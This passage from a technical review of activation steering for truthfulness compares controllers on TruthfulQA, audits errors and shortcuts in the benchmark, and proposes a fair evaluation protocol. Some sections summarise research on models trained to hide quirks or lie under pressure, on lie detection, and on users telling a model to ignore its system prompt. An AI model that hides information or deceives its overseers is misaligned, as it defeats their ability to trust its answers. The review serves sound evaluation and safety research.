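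| Qwen-2.5-14B | 53.2 (78.8) | 55.9 (61.0) | 57.0 (79.0) | 53.3 (80.2) | 61.5 (75.9) | 71.6 (78.1) | 76.3 (71.7) |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 55.3 (82.8) | – | 53.2 (83.0) | – | 78.5 (79.2) | – | 84.7 (75.4) |

The asterisks mark two entries that are probably not both correct, as explained below.

### Gains, costs and margins

On Qwen2.5-32B, A-LQR raised the combined score from 55.3% to 84.7%. For comparison, 87% of the human participant's answers in 2021 were both true and informative. A-LQR also raised the model's share of true answers from 57.0% to 86.8%, or about 240 more true answers across the 817 questions. A-LQR's smallest gain on any model was 17.4 points, on Llama-3-8B. Inference-Time Intervention lowered the score on three of the seven models.

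The largest gains in truthfulness came with the largest losses in MMLU accuracy. A-LQR lowered MMLU accuracy by 7.1 points on Qwen2.5-14B and 7.4 points on Qwen2.5-32B, the two models whose truthfulness improved most. On the 32B model, Setpoint-PID raised truthfulness by 23.2 points and lowered MMLU accuracy by 3.6. A-LQR raised truthfulness by 6.2 points more, but its MMLU loss was about twice as large.

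MMLU scores for the small models are too noisy to detect a drop of a few points. Without steering, Llama-3.2-1B scored 29.6% in the truthfulness experiments and 33.6% in the toxicity experiments, and Gemma-2-2B scored 51.9% and 54.5%. The unsteered scores of the two larger Qwen models each changed by less than a point between experiments, so their losses under steering are probably real.

It is a little odd that truthfulness and MMLU scores moved in opposite directions. MMLU questions also have true answers, so we would not expect a controller that made a model more truthful in general to make it worse at picking them. Perhaps the steering disrupted the multiple-choice format, or perhaps the steering direction favours a way of answering that suits TruthfulQA in particular. Later evidence makes the second possibility more worrying.

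Good methods can differ by very little. On Llama-3-8B, A-LQR scored 63.6%, Setpoint-PID 63.0% and ODESteer 62.4%, and each figure varied by more than a point between runs. A-LQR gave only about seven more true answers than Setpoint-PID. Because the benchmark has 817 questions, a score near 64% also has a standard error of about 1.7 points, although comparing two methods on the same questions is somewhat more precise. The three methods are effectively tied on this benchmark for this model, but ODESteer lost five points on MMLU, while the other two lost almost nothing.

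### What feedback and planning contribute

Some of the methods share enough parts to suggest where the improvements come from. PID-AcT stores its corrections in advance, while Setpoint-PID measures the error as the model runs. A-LQR also measures the error as the model runs and uses the same directions and setpoint formula as Setpoint-PID, but it plans its feedback gains from the layers' Jacobians. The table shows the change in the combined score from one method to the next, with the change in MMLU in brackets. It leaves out the two doubtful PID-AcT entries.

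| Model | From PID-AcT to Setpoint-PID | From Setpoint-PID to A-LQR |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | +9.9 (−1.5) | −0.1 (−1.6) |
| Gemma-2-2B | – | +9.6 (−2.0) |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | +3.6 (−3.4) | +8.5 (+1.8) |
| Llama-3-8B | – | +0.6 (+0.6) |
| Gemma-2-9B | +15.5 (−2.2) | +3.6 (0.0) |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | +8.2 (−4.3) | +14.8 (−4.2) |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | – | +6.2 (−3.8) |

Live measurement appears to add about nine points on average and planning about six, but a fixed method with a stronger push might have gained some of those points too. Setpoint-PID had lower MMLU accuracy than PID-AcT on all four models, as expected if it simply pushed harder. The same is true of A-LQR on the two larger Qwen models.

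The best evidence for planning comes from Qwen-2.5-3B and Gemma-2-9B, which answered more truthfully with A-LQR than with Setpoint-PID and scored no worse on MMLU. For toxicity, Skifstad and colleagues compared the two controllers at several strengths. A similar comparison for truthfulness, with the combined score plotted against MMLU, would show whether planning gives a better trade-off or only steers the model more strongly.

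ODESteer edits a single layer and does not plan across layers, yet it beat Setpoint-PID on three of six models by 5 to 10 points. On Qwen-2.5-14B, it gained 18.4 points and lost only 0.7 on MMLU, while A-LQR gained 23.1 and lost 7.1. ODESteer would be a reasonable choice there for someone who wanted to keep the model's general knowledge. A better steering direction, one that varies with the activation, therefore seems to help about as much as planning across layers.

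### Errors in the table

Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B have identical results for PID-AcT, with a combined score of 58.07 ± 1.36, 62.96% of answers true and 92.26% informative. They also have the same Linear-AcT score, 50.07 ± 1.58. Two different models are very unlikely to agree to two decimal places on every truthfulness figure, including the variation between runs. Their MMLU figures differ, so someone probably copied the truthfulness entries from one model's rows to the other's. The appendix of the April 2026 preprint contains the same duplicates.

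The combined score should equal the product of the true and informative percentages. It does in both cases, so this check can't show which model the figures belong to. The same check shows two errors elsewhere, both for Mean-AcT. On Gemma-2-9B, 56.06% true and 86.10% informative give a product of 48.3, but the paper lists 53.87. An informative share of 96.10% would give 53.87, so this looks like a typing error. On Qwen-2.5-14B, the percentages for Mean-AcT are the same as those for Linear-AcT, and their product matches only Linear-AcT's combined score.

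None of this affects A-LQR's results, but it matters for PID Steering because PID-AcT's two largest gains over the unsteered models, 9.4 and 11.9 points, come from the duplicated entries. On the other four models, PID-AcT gained 8.0, 6.9, 3.2 and 0.1 points.

### Directions learned from the benchmark

Skifstad and colleagues built their steering directions by joining TruthfulQA's questions to the true and false answers in its multiple-choice part. They then tested on the open-ended part, which has the same questions, and they do not describe setting any aside for testing. Other researchers use separate questions for fitting and testing. *IDEEA* (2026), which tests a method that chooses a steering direction for each input, fits everything on half of the questions and evaluates only on the other half.

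This overlap is bad practice, but it may not have inflated the scores much. Zhao and colleagues tested ODESteer on held-out questions and raised Llama-3.1-8B's score from 45.0% to 63.2%. Skifstad and colleagues gave ODESteer the same overlapping data as the other methods and raised the score of Llama-3-8B, a very similar model, from 46.2% to 62.4%. ODESteer fits thousands of features, so it should be more prone to memorising particular questions than a difference of means. If the overlap had helped much, ODESteer's gain should have been clearly larger in the second experiment, but it was slightly smaller.

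A held-out split doesn't help with features that true answers tend to share across TruthfulQA. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) found several. They described each answer in the benchmark's binary version, which has 790 pairs of one true and one false answer, by six surface features: number of negations, whether it opens with a negation, rate of hedging words, word count, average word length and variety of vocabulary. A logistic regression on these features, without access to the questions, classified 68.9% of the answers correctly. Without the count of negations, its accuracy fell to 62.5%. According to the paper's project page, 25% of true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of false ones.

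Namjoo and colleagues point out that TruthfulQA's questions often call for a negative answer because they concern misconceptions. A probe or steering direction trained on such data may therefore learn features such as negation instead of truth. They trained probes on TruthfulQA's answers and tested them on two sets of 131 new pairs of true and false answers. A language model wrote the pairs, and a second model and then a person checked them. In one set, the false answer has features that usually mark a true one, such as an opening negation, and the true answer is a plain positive statement. The other set contains ordinary questions on neutral topics. The table shows how often the probe ranked the true answer above the false one for the six generative models in the test with 0.5 to 4 billion parameters. Guessing would give 50%.

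| Model | Ordinary questions | Reversed features | Reversed features, cleaned training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 63.4% | 26.7% | 45.0% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 64.1% | 42.7% | 63.4% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 61.1% | 43.5% | 58.0% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 67.9% | 47.3% | 51.9% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 61.1% | 58.8% | 57.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 66.4% | 58.8% | 63.4% |

The probe on Llama-3.2-3B ranked the false answer higher almost three-quarters of the time when the features were reversed. Training it on a cleaned set of 476 pairs helped a lot, but a random set of 476 pairs did not. The two larger Qwen models depended on these features much less, which is mildly reassuring because A-LQR's biggest gains were on Qwen models. But nobody ran this test on the 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions.

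TruthfulQA's true answers contain more negations than its false ones, so steering along the difference of means may partly steer a model toward denial. This would raise scores on TruthfulQA, where denying the suggestion in the question is usually right, but cause errors elsewhere. For example, a model biased toward "no" would wrongly deny that octopuses have three hearts. ODESteer's answer "None" to the question about banned books in France is the kind of error this bias would produce, though one example is weak evidence.

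Recomputing the directions from the 476 cleaned pairs would show how much of the gain remains. Testing the steered models on questions whose surprising answer is true would also help.

### How to clean the answer pairs

The cleaning method, Audit-Prune, looks for the pairs that do most to make the shortcut work. For each pair $i$ and surface feature $f$, let $\Delta z_{i,f}$ be the true answer's value minus the false answer's, in standard deviations, and let $\beta_f$ be the classifier's weight on the feature. The pair's score is

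$$b_i = \sum_f |\beta_f|\,|\Delta z_{i,f}|,$$

where the sum includes only those features on which the pair differs in the same direction as the dataset does on average. Suppose true answers generally contain more negations, and the classifier gives this feature a weight of 0.8. A pair whose true answer has 1.5 standard deviations more negations than its false one adds 1.2 to its score. A pair with the opposite difference adds nothing, and it is useful to keep because it works against the shortcut.

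Audit-Prune removes the pair with the highest score, refits the classifier, and repeats this until the classifier's AUC is at most 0.53. It then puts back any pairs that don't raise the AUC above that limit. On TruthfulQA, this kept 476 of the 790 pairs and cut the classifier's accuracy from 68.9% to 52.2%. Rankings of 14 language models on the pruned and full sets correlated at 0.915, so the pruned set seems to measure much the same thing. However, Audit-Prune covers only these six features, and there may be other shortcuts.

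The same audit also casts doubt on HaluEval QA, where the hallucinated answers average 11.2 words and the correct ones 2.3. The six features alone reach an AUC of 0.973 on this benchmark, so the AUCs of about 0.98 that Cherukuri and Varshney reported there for three small models may reflect little more than answer length.

### Multiple-choice versions

Answer-choice shortcuts affect many papers that report TruthfulQA accuracy, though they don't directly affect the comparison by Skifstad and colleagues, which scores open-ended answers. The original multiple-choice version lists one correct answer with four or five incorrect ones. The benchmark's creators wrote many of the incorrect answers as paraphrases of each other, so a model shown the whole list can do well by picking the odd one out. *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025) showed that a simple decision tree could reach 79.6% accuracy without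 using the question.

The creators responded in January 2025 with the binary version, which they describe in *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA*. Having only two options removes the odd one out but not the surface features that Namjoo and colleagues measured. They also cite a small language model, Qwen3-4B, that other researchers fine-tuned and tested on the answer options without the questions. It reached 83% on the new version.

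### Age and training data

TruthfulQA dates from 2021, and the correct answers to some of its questions change over time. Namjoo and colleagues found four time-sensitive items and one duplicate pair in tinyTruthfulQA, a 100-question selection meant to stand in for the full benchmark. If the full set has the same proportion, about 33 of its 817 questions are time-sensitive, which is more than enough to change the ranking of methods with similar scores.

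TruthfulQA also no longer seems to be a standard test for leading models. Granite 3.3 8B Instruct, a small model, had the highest score on one public leaderboard in May 2026, so the developers of the strongest models have apparently stopped reporting their scores there. Recent models come close to the human score on the binary version of the benchmark.

Every question and reference answer has been online for years. The dataset card for TensorFlow's *truthful_qa* lists a single split of 817 questions and no hidden test set. Models trained in 2024, such as those in the comparison, have very likely seen at least some of this material, but it is hard to tell how much. *BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for finding flaws in multiple-choice benchmarks, searches the web for copies of test questions. With Google as the search engine and GPT-5 as the judge, it correctly classified 71% of items as contaminated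 or clean.

Contamination can affect the steered and unsteered versions of a model differently, even though both have the same training data. Suppose a model has memorised a reference answer but usually repeats the myth, because the myth is far more common in its training data. Steering along a direction built from TruthfulQA's answers could bring out the memorised answer. The improvement on that question would be real, but it would not be evidence of improvement on questions the model has never seen. The new pairs written by Namjoo and colleagues cover the same kinds of misconception, so they would be a reasonable place to start checking for this effect.

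### Judges and non-answers

Lin and colleagues, who introduced the benchmark, fine-tuned GPT-3 to predict whether humans would judge an answer true. It was right for 90% to 96% of answers from models whose answers it had not been trained on. If the Llama-2 judges that later replaced it are about as accurate, they misjudge about 30 to 80 of the 817 answers, while the leading methods on Llama-3-8B differ by at most about 14 true answers.

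Random errors would mostly shrink the differences between methods. A judge that was right 93% of the time on true and false answers alike would make a real improvement from 50% to 80% look like one from 50% to about 76%. Systematic errors are a bigger problem. The judges were trained on labelled TruthfulQA answers, and the steering directions also came from TruthfulQA answers. If both picked up the link between negation and truth, steering would produce the style that the judges tend to accept. Human grading of a few hundred steered answers would show whether this happens.

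The benchmark gives credit for non-answers, but this is easier to deal with because the combined score penalises them. On Llama-3.2-1B, the fixed vector raised the share of true answers from 42.4% to 62.4% but lowered the share of informative answers from 94.8% to 53.8%, and the combined score fell below the unsteered model's.

Evasive answers can't explain most of A-LQR's gains. On Gemma-2-2B, it raised the share of true answers by 22.6 points and the share of uninformative answers by only 3.4 points. Even if all the additional uninformative answers counted as true, they would account for less than a sixth of the gain. The informativeness score does not rule out a bias toward denial, though, because "No, it doesn't" counts as an informative answer.

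The combined score can also hide differences that matter to users. On Gemma-2-2B, the fixed vector scored 59.0% and Setpoint-PID 58.3%, but the fixed vector's answers were more often true (67.9% against 62.1%) and less often informative (86.8% against 93.9%). The fixed vector might well suit a medical service better, and Setpoint-PID a general search tool. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, 2026) reviews 116 works and argues for separately measuring factual correctness, informativeness and the share of questions answered.

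### Replications and newer models

The truthfulness results for A-LQR and Setpoint-PID come from the researchers who designed each method. No independent team seems to have repeated A-LQR's test.

ODESteer has the best support, since two teams found gains of 16 to 18 points on closely related Llama models. Their findings on its side effects differ, with Zhao and colleagues reporting a loss of 0.9 points on MMLU and Skifstad and colleagues a loss of 5.1 points. Inference-Time Intervention also scored similarly on these two models, at 54.4% in one paper and 53.2% in the other, so its failures on the Gemma models may be specific to those models or to how Skifstad and colleagues set it up there.

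The comparison by Skifstad and colleagues is the independent test of PID Steering, and its results are modest apart from the doubtful entries. Nguyen and colleagues used tinyTruthfulQA only to check for side effects while steering models to comply with harmful requests. Across eight models, PID Steering left the score unchanged or lowered it by up to 2.6 points. These scores don't show how the method would perform if it were used to make models more truthful.

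*High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) also steers Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, the two models in the duplicated rows, toward truthfulness. Its results can't show which rows are right, because it compares its new method only with Mean-AcT and no steering. It uses just 81 TruthfulQA questions, some to find the steering directions and the rest for testing. If the split is even, each score is based on about 40 questions and has a standard error of up to 8 points.

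The lack of replications is not surprising, since 29 of the 48 works on editing internal states in Huang's review date from 2026. The truthfulness comparison also used older models. All seven came out in 2024, and the largest has 32 billion parameters. Skifstad and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-70B only on toxicity, where A-LQR was much less effective than on the smaller models. Herbster and colleagues steered a newer model, Qwen3.6-27B, but toward honesty and with simpler rules. A-LQR's truthfulness gains were largest on the biggest model tested for truthfulness, so steering should not be assumed to stop working at larger scales. The toxicity result for Llama-3.1-70B is still a reason not to extrapolate the trend.

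## Designing a fair comparison with simple baselines

Skifstad and colleagues compared A-LQR only with other ways of editing activations. Their tests therefore cannot show whether adding one sentence to the prompt, or light fine-tuning, would have made the models just as truthful. The tests also cannot show how much of the gain came from feedback and how much from steering more strongly in a good direction.

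### The rivals

Each simple baseline corresponds to a different explanation for a controller's success. If the controller beats a baseline in a fair test, that explanation doesn't fully account for its success.

| Rival | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| An instruction to answer truthfully | the model only needed to be asked |
| A few example answers in the prompt | the model only needed to see what a good answer looks like |
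| A fixed vector in the controller's direction | any push that way would do |
| A random vector of equal size | any disturbance of that size would do |
| Abstaining when output confidence is low | the controller mostly withholds doubtful answers |
| Light fine-tuning on the same labels | the labels do the work, however one applies them |

A random steering vector can be too weak a control. In a space of thousands of dimensions, it is almost orthogonal to any direction the model uses, so it may do very little. A stricter control is to shuffle the true and false labels, recompute the difference of means, and rescale it to the original length. The resulting vector lies among directions in which activations normally vary but carries no information about truth. Several shuffles are better than one, because a single shuffled vector could help or hurt by chance.

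The confidence rule replaces an answer with "I don't know" if the model's confidence in it is too low, as measured, for instance, by the average log-probability of the answer's tokens. It needs no access to activations. It should work best when the model is guessing and worst on myths, which a model can repeat with high confidence.

Light fine-tuning usually means LoRA, which keeps a weight matrix $W$ fixed and learns two thin matrices, $A$ and $B$, whose product is added to it to give $W' = W + AB$. For a 3,584 × 3,584 matrix and a rank of 4, LoRA trains 28,672 numbers instead of about 12.8 million.

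### AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known test of steering against prompting and fine-tuning. Each method had to make Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B include a given concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, in their answers to ordinary instructions. The test used 500 concepts for each of two layers in each model, with 144 training examples per concept.

A language model rated every answer 0, 1 or 2 for presence of the concept ($c$), relevance to the instruction ($i$) and fluency ($f$). The overall score is the harmonic mean,

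$$\frac{3}{1/c + 1/i + 1/f},$$

which is zero if any of the three is zero. Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5. For each concept, the researchers tried 14 steering strengths on ten instructions, picked the best strength on five of them and reported the score on the other five.

The table gives average scores. The detection column shows how well each method recognised a concept in finished text.

| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
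|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT, a small trained edit to activations | – | 0.741 |
| Full fine-tuning (2B model, 20 concepts) | – | 0.676 |
| LoRA | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a trained steering vector | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Probe weights | 0.940 | 0.098 |

The difference-of-means direction was the best detector, but its steering score was only about a quarter of prompting's. Most controllers researchers have tested on truthfulness push along a similar direction. Such a controller could clearly outperform a fixed vector and still steer less effectively than a sentence in the prompt.

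AxBench probably overstates prompting's advantage over steering for truthfulness, because a model can easily follow an instruction to mention a bridge, whereas an instruction to be truthful doesn't identify which of the model's answers are myths. Still, example answers in the prompt also beat Inference-Time Intervention on TruthfulQA when Li and colleagues compared them on LLaMA-7B.

### Better vectors and better baselines

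Later work narrowed the gap with prompting by training the vectors differently. *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (2025) trains a vector on pairs of answers with and without the concept, so that adding the vector favours answers with the concept and subtracting it favours answers without it. On the 2B model, this method scored higher than prompting at one layer (0.756 against 0.698) and lower at the other. On Gemma-3-27B, prompting scored higher (1.547 against 1.269).

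Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, trained an edit to imitate what a prompt does inside the model. They ran the same answer with and without a steering prompt and subtracted the activations. The prompt changed some tokens a great deal and others hardly at all. Their edit therefore computes a strength for each token from its activation $z$:

$$z' = z + \alpha\,\max(0,\; w^\top z + b)\,v.$$

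This is a closed loop without a setpoint. Applied at every layer, it scored 0.871 on AxBench's 2B model and 1.120 on the 9B model, while prompting scored 0.731 and 1.075. However, the answers on the 2B model became less relevant to the instruction. Fixed vectors trained in the same way scored 0.783 and 1.053, so letting the strength depend on the activation added about 0.09 and 0.07.

A second experiment shows how much the choice of baseline matters. Heyman and Vandeputte steered chat models toward evil, sycophancy and hallucination. They adjusted each method's strength until its answers were as coherent as those from prompting, then compared how strongly the answers showed each trait on a scale of 0 to 100.

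| Method | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 91.5 | 95.7 | 71.6 |
| Difference of means, one layer | 28.9 | 30.2 | 34.8 |
| Trained fixed vector, one layer | 57.4 | 50.1 | 48.8 |
| Trained vector, strength set per token, one layer | 66.8 | 74.7 | 60.9 |
| Trained fixed vectors, every layer | 95.8 | 91.3 | 83.6 |
| Trained vectors, strength set per token, every layer | 92.5 | 96.4 | 83.9 |

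The one-layer closed loop would appear about twice as effective if it were compared only with a difference-of-means vector. Its advantage over a fixed vector trained the same way is 9 to 25 points. When both methods edit every layer, that advantage nearly disappears, and on one model the fixed vectors do better. Heyman and Vandeputte suggest that the model itself moves the effect of a constant edit to the appropriate places in later layers. If truthfulness works similarly, live measurement at each layer could be redundant once the fixed vectors are good enough.

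Researchers disagree about whether prompting is a fair baseline. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, brought sparse autoencoder features close to LoRA's score by choosing and labelling them better, but the features still trailed prompting. They note that the comparison can seem unfair to steering because developers train chat models to follow instructions. That hardly matters to someone who only wants a truthful model. The comparison can also be unfair to prompting. Eshraghi and colleagues found that CLABS beat a carefully written prompt at all but the smallest budgets, but they used base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions.

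Prompting is weakest when another part of the prompt contradicts it. In *Improved Representation Steering*, users told Gemma-3-27B to ignore a system prompt that banned certain content or formats. The better of two prompt-based defences scored 0.275 out of 2, while a steering vector scored 0.734. Similarly, Glover found that steering overrode an order to deceive far more often than a request for honesty did.

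Prompting and steering can also be combined. When Heyman and Vandeputte tested Gemma-2-9B on formatting instructions, prompting alone succeeded 85.7% of the time, the best steering method alone 71.9%, and the best combination 93.1%. A test of a controller should therefore compare the prompt alone with the prompt plus the controller, since a sensible designer would use the prompt anyway.

### Honesty and sham treatments

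Comparisons on honesty have mostly favoured prompting and fine-tuning. In *Evaluating Honesty and Lie Detection in AI Models*, Anthropic researchers raised honesty from 27% to 65% by fine-tuning on general honesty data. According to the digest *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of November 2025*, fine-tuning and prompting outperformed probes and steering vectors in that study.

Herbster and colleagues dispute the pessimism about steering. Their method cut dishonesty on MASK by 60%, which they contrast with a 15% cut from steering in the Anthropic work. The two figures come from different experiments, so they don't settle much. A more telling comparison uses AuditBench, where developers train a model to hide a quirk and an investigator tries to uncover it. The honesty vector from Herbster and colleagues produced confessions 80% of the time, against 40% for the benchmark creators'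 own steering tool. Two versions of the same basic technique can thus differ by a factor of two, and a quickly built baseline may be the worse version.

*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) tuned each method on the same budget of 10 questions and tested its best version on 90 others. The paper studied two Qwen3 models that often answer falsely on censored political topics but sometimes answer correctly, which shows that they have the information. Almost every method helped. The most reliable were example answers, fine-tuning on general honesty data, and a prompt that bypassed the chat format. Steering along a difference of means was less reliable. Prompts need tuning as much as steering gains do, since one model did best when told to be completely honest and the other when told it was a neutral encyclopedia.

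Filling the prompt with ordinary chat examples unrelated to truthfulness, as a sham treatment, made the answers notably more honest. Fine-tuning on a standard chat dataset also helped. Some of the benefit evidently came from disrupting the habit of censorship rather than from anything about honesty. A controller could improve honesty in the same way, which is another reason to test random vectors.

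Fine-tuning experiments also need a sham control, such as a group of models trained on false labels. *Models don't seem to be dishonest in the way humans are* describes training models on either true or false labels, then testing them on other tasks, including the 90 censorship questions. Training changed the models' answers to those questions by the same amount with either set of labels. Without the false-label group, one could easily have credited the change to honesty training.

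### Replaying corrections from other questions

Unlike a fixed vector, a feedback controller applies pushes that respond to the current state. These pushes also vary in size across layers and tokens, and some may point in the opposite direction. If the controller outperforms the fixed vector, any of these differences could be the reason. To isolate the effect of feedback, the baseline must apply pushes identical to the controller's except that they don't respond to the current state.

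Recordings supply them. Let $u_{t,k}(q)$ be the correction that the controller made at token $t$ and layer $k$ while the model answered question $q$. After recording these for every question, shuffle the questions so that each gets a different partner $q'$, and run the model again with

$$u_{t,k}^{\text{replay}}(q) = u_{t,k}(q').$$

Apart from differences in answer length, the test set as a whole receives the same pushes, at the same layers and the same points in the answer, and the only change is that the pushes are no longer matched to the questions.

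Take the earlier example of two activations that read 3 and 6, with a setpoint of 5.

| | First activation | Second activation | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback | 3 + 2 = 5 | 6 − 1 = 5 | 5 |
| Replay | 3 − 1 = 2 | 6 + 2 = 8 | 5 |
| Fixed vector with the average push | 3 + 0.5 = 3.5 | 6 + 0.5 = 6.5 | 5 |

All three raise the average reading to 5. If replay made the answers as truthful as feedback did, measuring the current state would have contributed nothing.

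However, the controller has to beat the best fixed vector as well as replay. Replay pushes some activations in the wrong direction, so it could make the model worse than a fixed vector would. Feedback might then beat replay only because replay does harm.

The control requires little storage for most designs. A-LQR always pushes along the same stored vector at a given layer, so the recording needs only one number per layer and token, or 1,600 numbers for a 32-layer model and a 50-token answer. A gate such as CLABS needs only a list of the tokens it steered. ODESteer would need whole vectors recorded because its steering direction changes. With backtracking, the replay also has to delete text at the recorded points.

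If corrections recorded on other questions in the same category work nearly as well as live feedback, the controller may only need to detect the topic. A second test averages a question's own corrections over its tokens. If this works as well as live feedback, the controller needs to set the amount of correction for each question but not its timing.

No published study of truthful steering seems to have used replay. The closest baseline is the random gate that Eshraghi and colleagues tested, which steers the same share of tokens as CLABS but picks them at random, so it does not match the timing of CLABS's steering within an answer.

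Checking the recorded corrections first can make the full experiment unnecessary. If the layer and the position in the answer explain 98% of the variation in the corrections, the controller does almost the same thing for every question, and a stored schedule could replace it.

### Non-answers

A controller can raise the truthful-times-informative score without producing any new right answers. Suppose that 50 of a model's 100 answers are right, 46 are false and 4 are non-answers, which count as true but uninformative. Then 54% of the answers are true and 96% are informative, so the product is 51.8%. Now suppose steering turns some of the false answers into "I don't know".

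| | Right | False | Non-answers | True | Informative | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before steering | 50 | 46 | 4 | 54% | 96% | 51.8% |
| 20 false answers withheld | 50 | 26 | 24 | 74% | 76% | 56.2% |
| All 46 withheld | 50 | 0 | 50 | 100% | 50% | 50.0% |

Withholding 20 false answers raises the score by 4.4 points. Withholding all 46 is surely even better for the user, but it lowers the score below where it started. If $r$ is the share of right answers and $n$ the share of non-answers, the score is $(r+n)(1-n)$, which peaks when non-answers make up half of the responses that aren't right answers. Weaker models can gain more from withholding false answers. With 30 right answers and 4 non-answers, this alone can raise the score from 32.6% to 42.3%.

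Reducing false answers is useful, but a confidence threshold can do that too, so the controller and the threshold should be compared at the same number of non-answers. Suppose the threshold, like the controller, withholds 20 more answers, 14 of them false and 6 right. That leaves 44 right and 32 false, so 58% of the remaining answers are right. The controller's figure in the table's second row is 66%, which would show that it is better at selecting which answers to withhold.

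The simplest remedy is to report correct answers, false answers and non-answers separately. Where a paper gives only the percentages of true answers and of informative answers, the share that are both is at least the sum of the two minus 100. For FASB, the backtracking method, that share was at least 79.7% after steering, compared with at most 66.8% before. So although FASB made the model more evasive, it also raised the share of answers that were both true and informative by at least 12.9 points.

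### How many questions

If a method gets a share $p$ of $n$ questions right, the standard error of its score is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, which is 1.7 points for a score of 60% on TruthfulQA's 817 questions. When two such scores come from independent sets of questions, the standard error of the difference is larger by a factor of $\sqrt 2$, and the scores must differ by

$$1.96 \times \sqrt{\frac{2 \times 0.6 \times 0.4}{817}} \approx 4.75 \text{ points}$$

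to be distinguishable at the 95% level. That is 39 questions. Small tests are hopeless for fine distinctions. With about 40 test questions, as in *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models*, two independent scores near 60% would have to differ by more than 21 points.

Testing both methods on the same questions helps because most of the noise is shared. A hard question lowers both scores without changing the difference between them, so only the questions on which the methods disagree affect the comparison. Suppose that the controller alone is right on 50 questions and a fixed vector alone on 30, while they agree on the other 737. The difference is 20 questions, or 2.4 points. If neither method were better, each disagreement would be like a coin toss, and 80 tosses come out at least as uneven as 50 to 30 only about 3% of the time. The difference is therefore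 statistically significant, although it would not have been in an unpaired test.

Pairing helps less when two methods often disagree. If only the first method is right on 160 questions and only the second is right on 140, the lead is still 20, but 300 fair coin tosses would often split at least that unevenly.

The truthful-times-informative score is not an average over questions, so the coin-toss test does not apply to it directly. Instead, one can draw 817 questions at random with replacement, recompute both methods' scores on the same draw, and repeat this several thousand times to see how much the difference varies. The ± figures in many papers describe variation between runs on the same questions and omit the larger uncertainty about whether other questions would give the same result.

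### A protocol

The steps below assume one model and one controller. They would take more work than a typical steering experiment, though most of that work is generating and grading answers.

1. **Collect three kinds of test.** For missing facts, use questions that the model never answers correctly under any prompt or in many samples; the right response is "I don't know". Mix in questions it can answer, to catch needless refusals. For misconceptions, include myths and an equal number of surprising truths, so that a habit of denial gains nothing. For deliberate lies, use scenarios that give the model a reason to deceive, along with similar ones where there is nothing to hide.

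2. **Check that the lies are lies.** An answer is a lie only if it contradicts what the model says when nothing pushes it to deceive, which is the comparison that Ren and colleagues make in MASK. Since the aim here is truthfulness, use only scenarios in which that unpressured answer is also correct. The comparison matters even for models that researchers have trained to lie. Cooney, Africa and Irving, in *Did you lie?*, show that many such models don't verifiably believe the opposite of what they say, which makes results obtained with them hard to interpret.

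3. **Split the data by question.** One part fits the probe and the directions, a second tunes every method, and a third stays untouched until the final test. All answers to a question belong in the same part. Some whole topics and some whole types of lie should appear only in the test. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that detectors fine-tuned on some kinds of lie barely beat a prompted model on unfamiliar ones.

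4. **Give every method the same labels.** *UniSteer* sets a reasonable standard here: *UniSteer* (2026) fits all its baselines on data from the same sources as its own method. Using all the labels matters too. In AxBench, fine-tuning saw only the examples that contained the concept, while a difference of means used both groups. For truthfulness, training on pairs of true and false answers would avoid this.

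5. **Give every method the same tuning effort.** *Improved Representation Steering* allowed 72 runs per method on its smaller models and 168 on the larger ones. The same allowance should cover the wording of the prompt, the choice of examples, the confidence threshold, and the layer and strength of the fixed vector. The final test needs fresh questions because the best of many settings is partly the luckiest. If 20 equally good settings each had an independent error of 1.7 points, the winner would look about 3 points better than it is.

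6. **Match the loss of ability.** Decide in advance how much general ability each method may cost, say one point on MMLU, and run each at the strongest setting that stays within the limit. Heyman and Vandeputte did this for coherence by searching over strengths and interpolating between the two nearest to the target. The check needs many questions. On 1,000 exam questions, a score near 65% has a standard error of 1.5 points, so a one-point loss could easily go unnoticed. Fluency in long answers needs a separate check.

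7. **Run all the versions on the test questions.** These are the unsteered model, the six rivals, the controller, the controller with the best prompt, and replay. The random vector and replay take their size from the controller and need no tuning.

8. **Grade without knowing the method.** Graders sort answers into right, false and non-answers, and people check a few hundred of the verdicts. Jørgensen and Hansen found answers on exactly the requested topic that AxBench's judge had marked as missing it, so automatic judges can fail even on simple tasks.

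9. **Compare the methods question by question, separately for each kind of test.** If two methods disagree on 10% of the questions, about 870 questions give an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 3 points. For a difference of 5 points, about 310 are enough.

Before the test, the designer should also write down the smallest gain that would justify the added complexity. Otherwise, finding no difference proves little. If feedback beats replay by 0.5 points, with a 95% interval from −1.5 to 2.5, the test rules out a gain of 3 points but not a gain of 2.

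Several results would count against feedback. The most direct would be replay or the best fixed vector scoring within the chosen margin of the controller, with an interval narrow enough to rule out a worthwhile gain. The controller's lead might also disappear when all methods are compared at the same loss of ability, which would mean that it had only steered more strongly. The lead might come from non-answers that a confidence threshold could have chosen equally well. Or the controller might deny surprising truths as often as it corrects myths, which would mean that it had learned to deny claims whether or not they were true.

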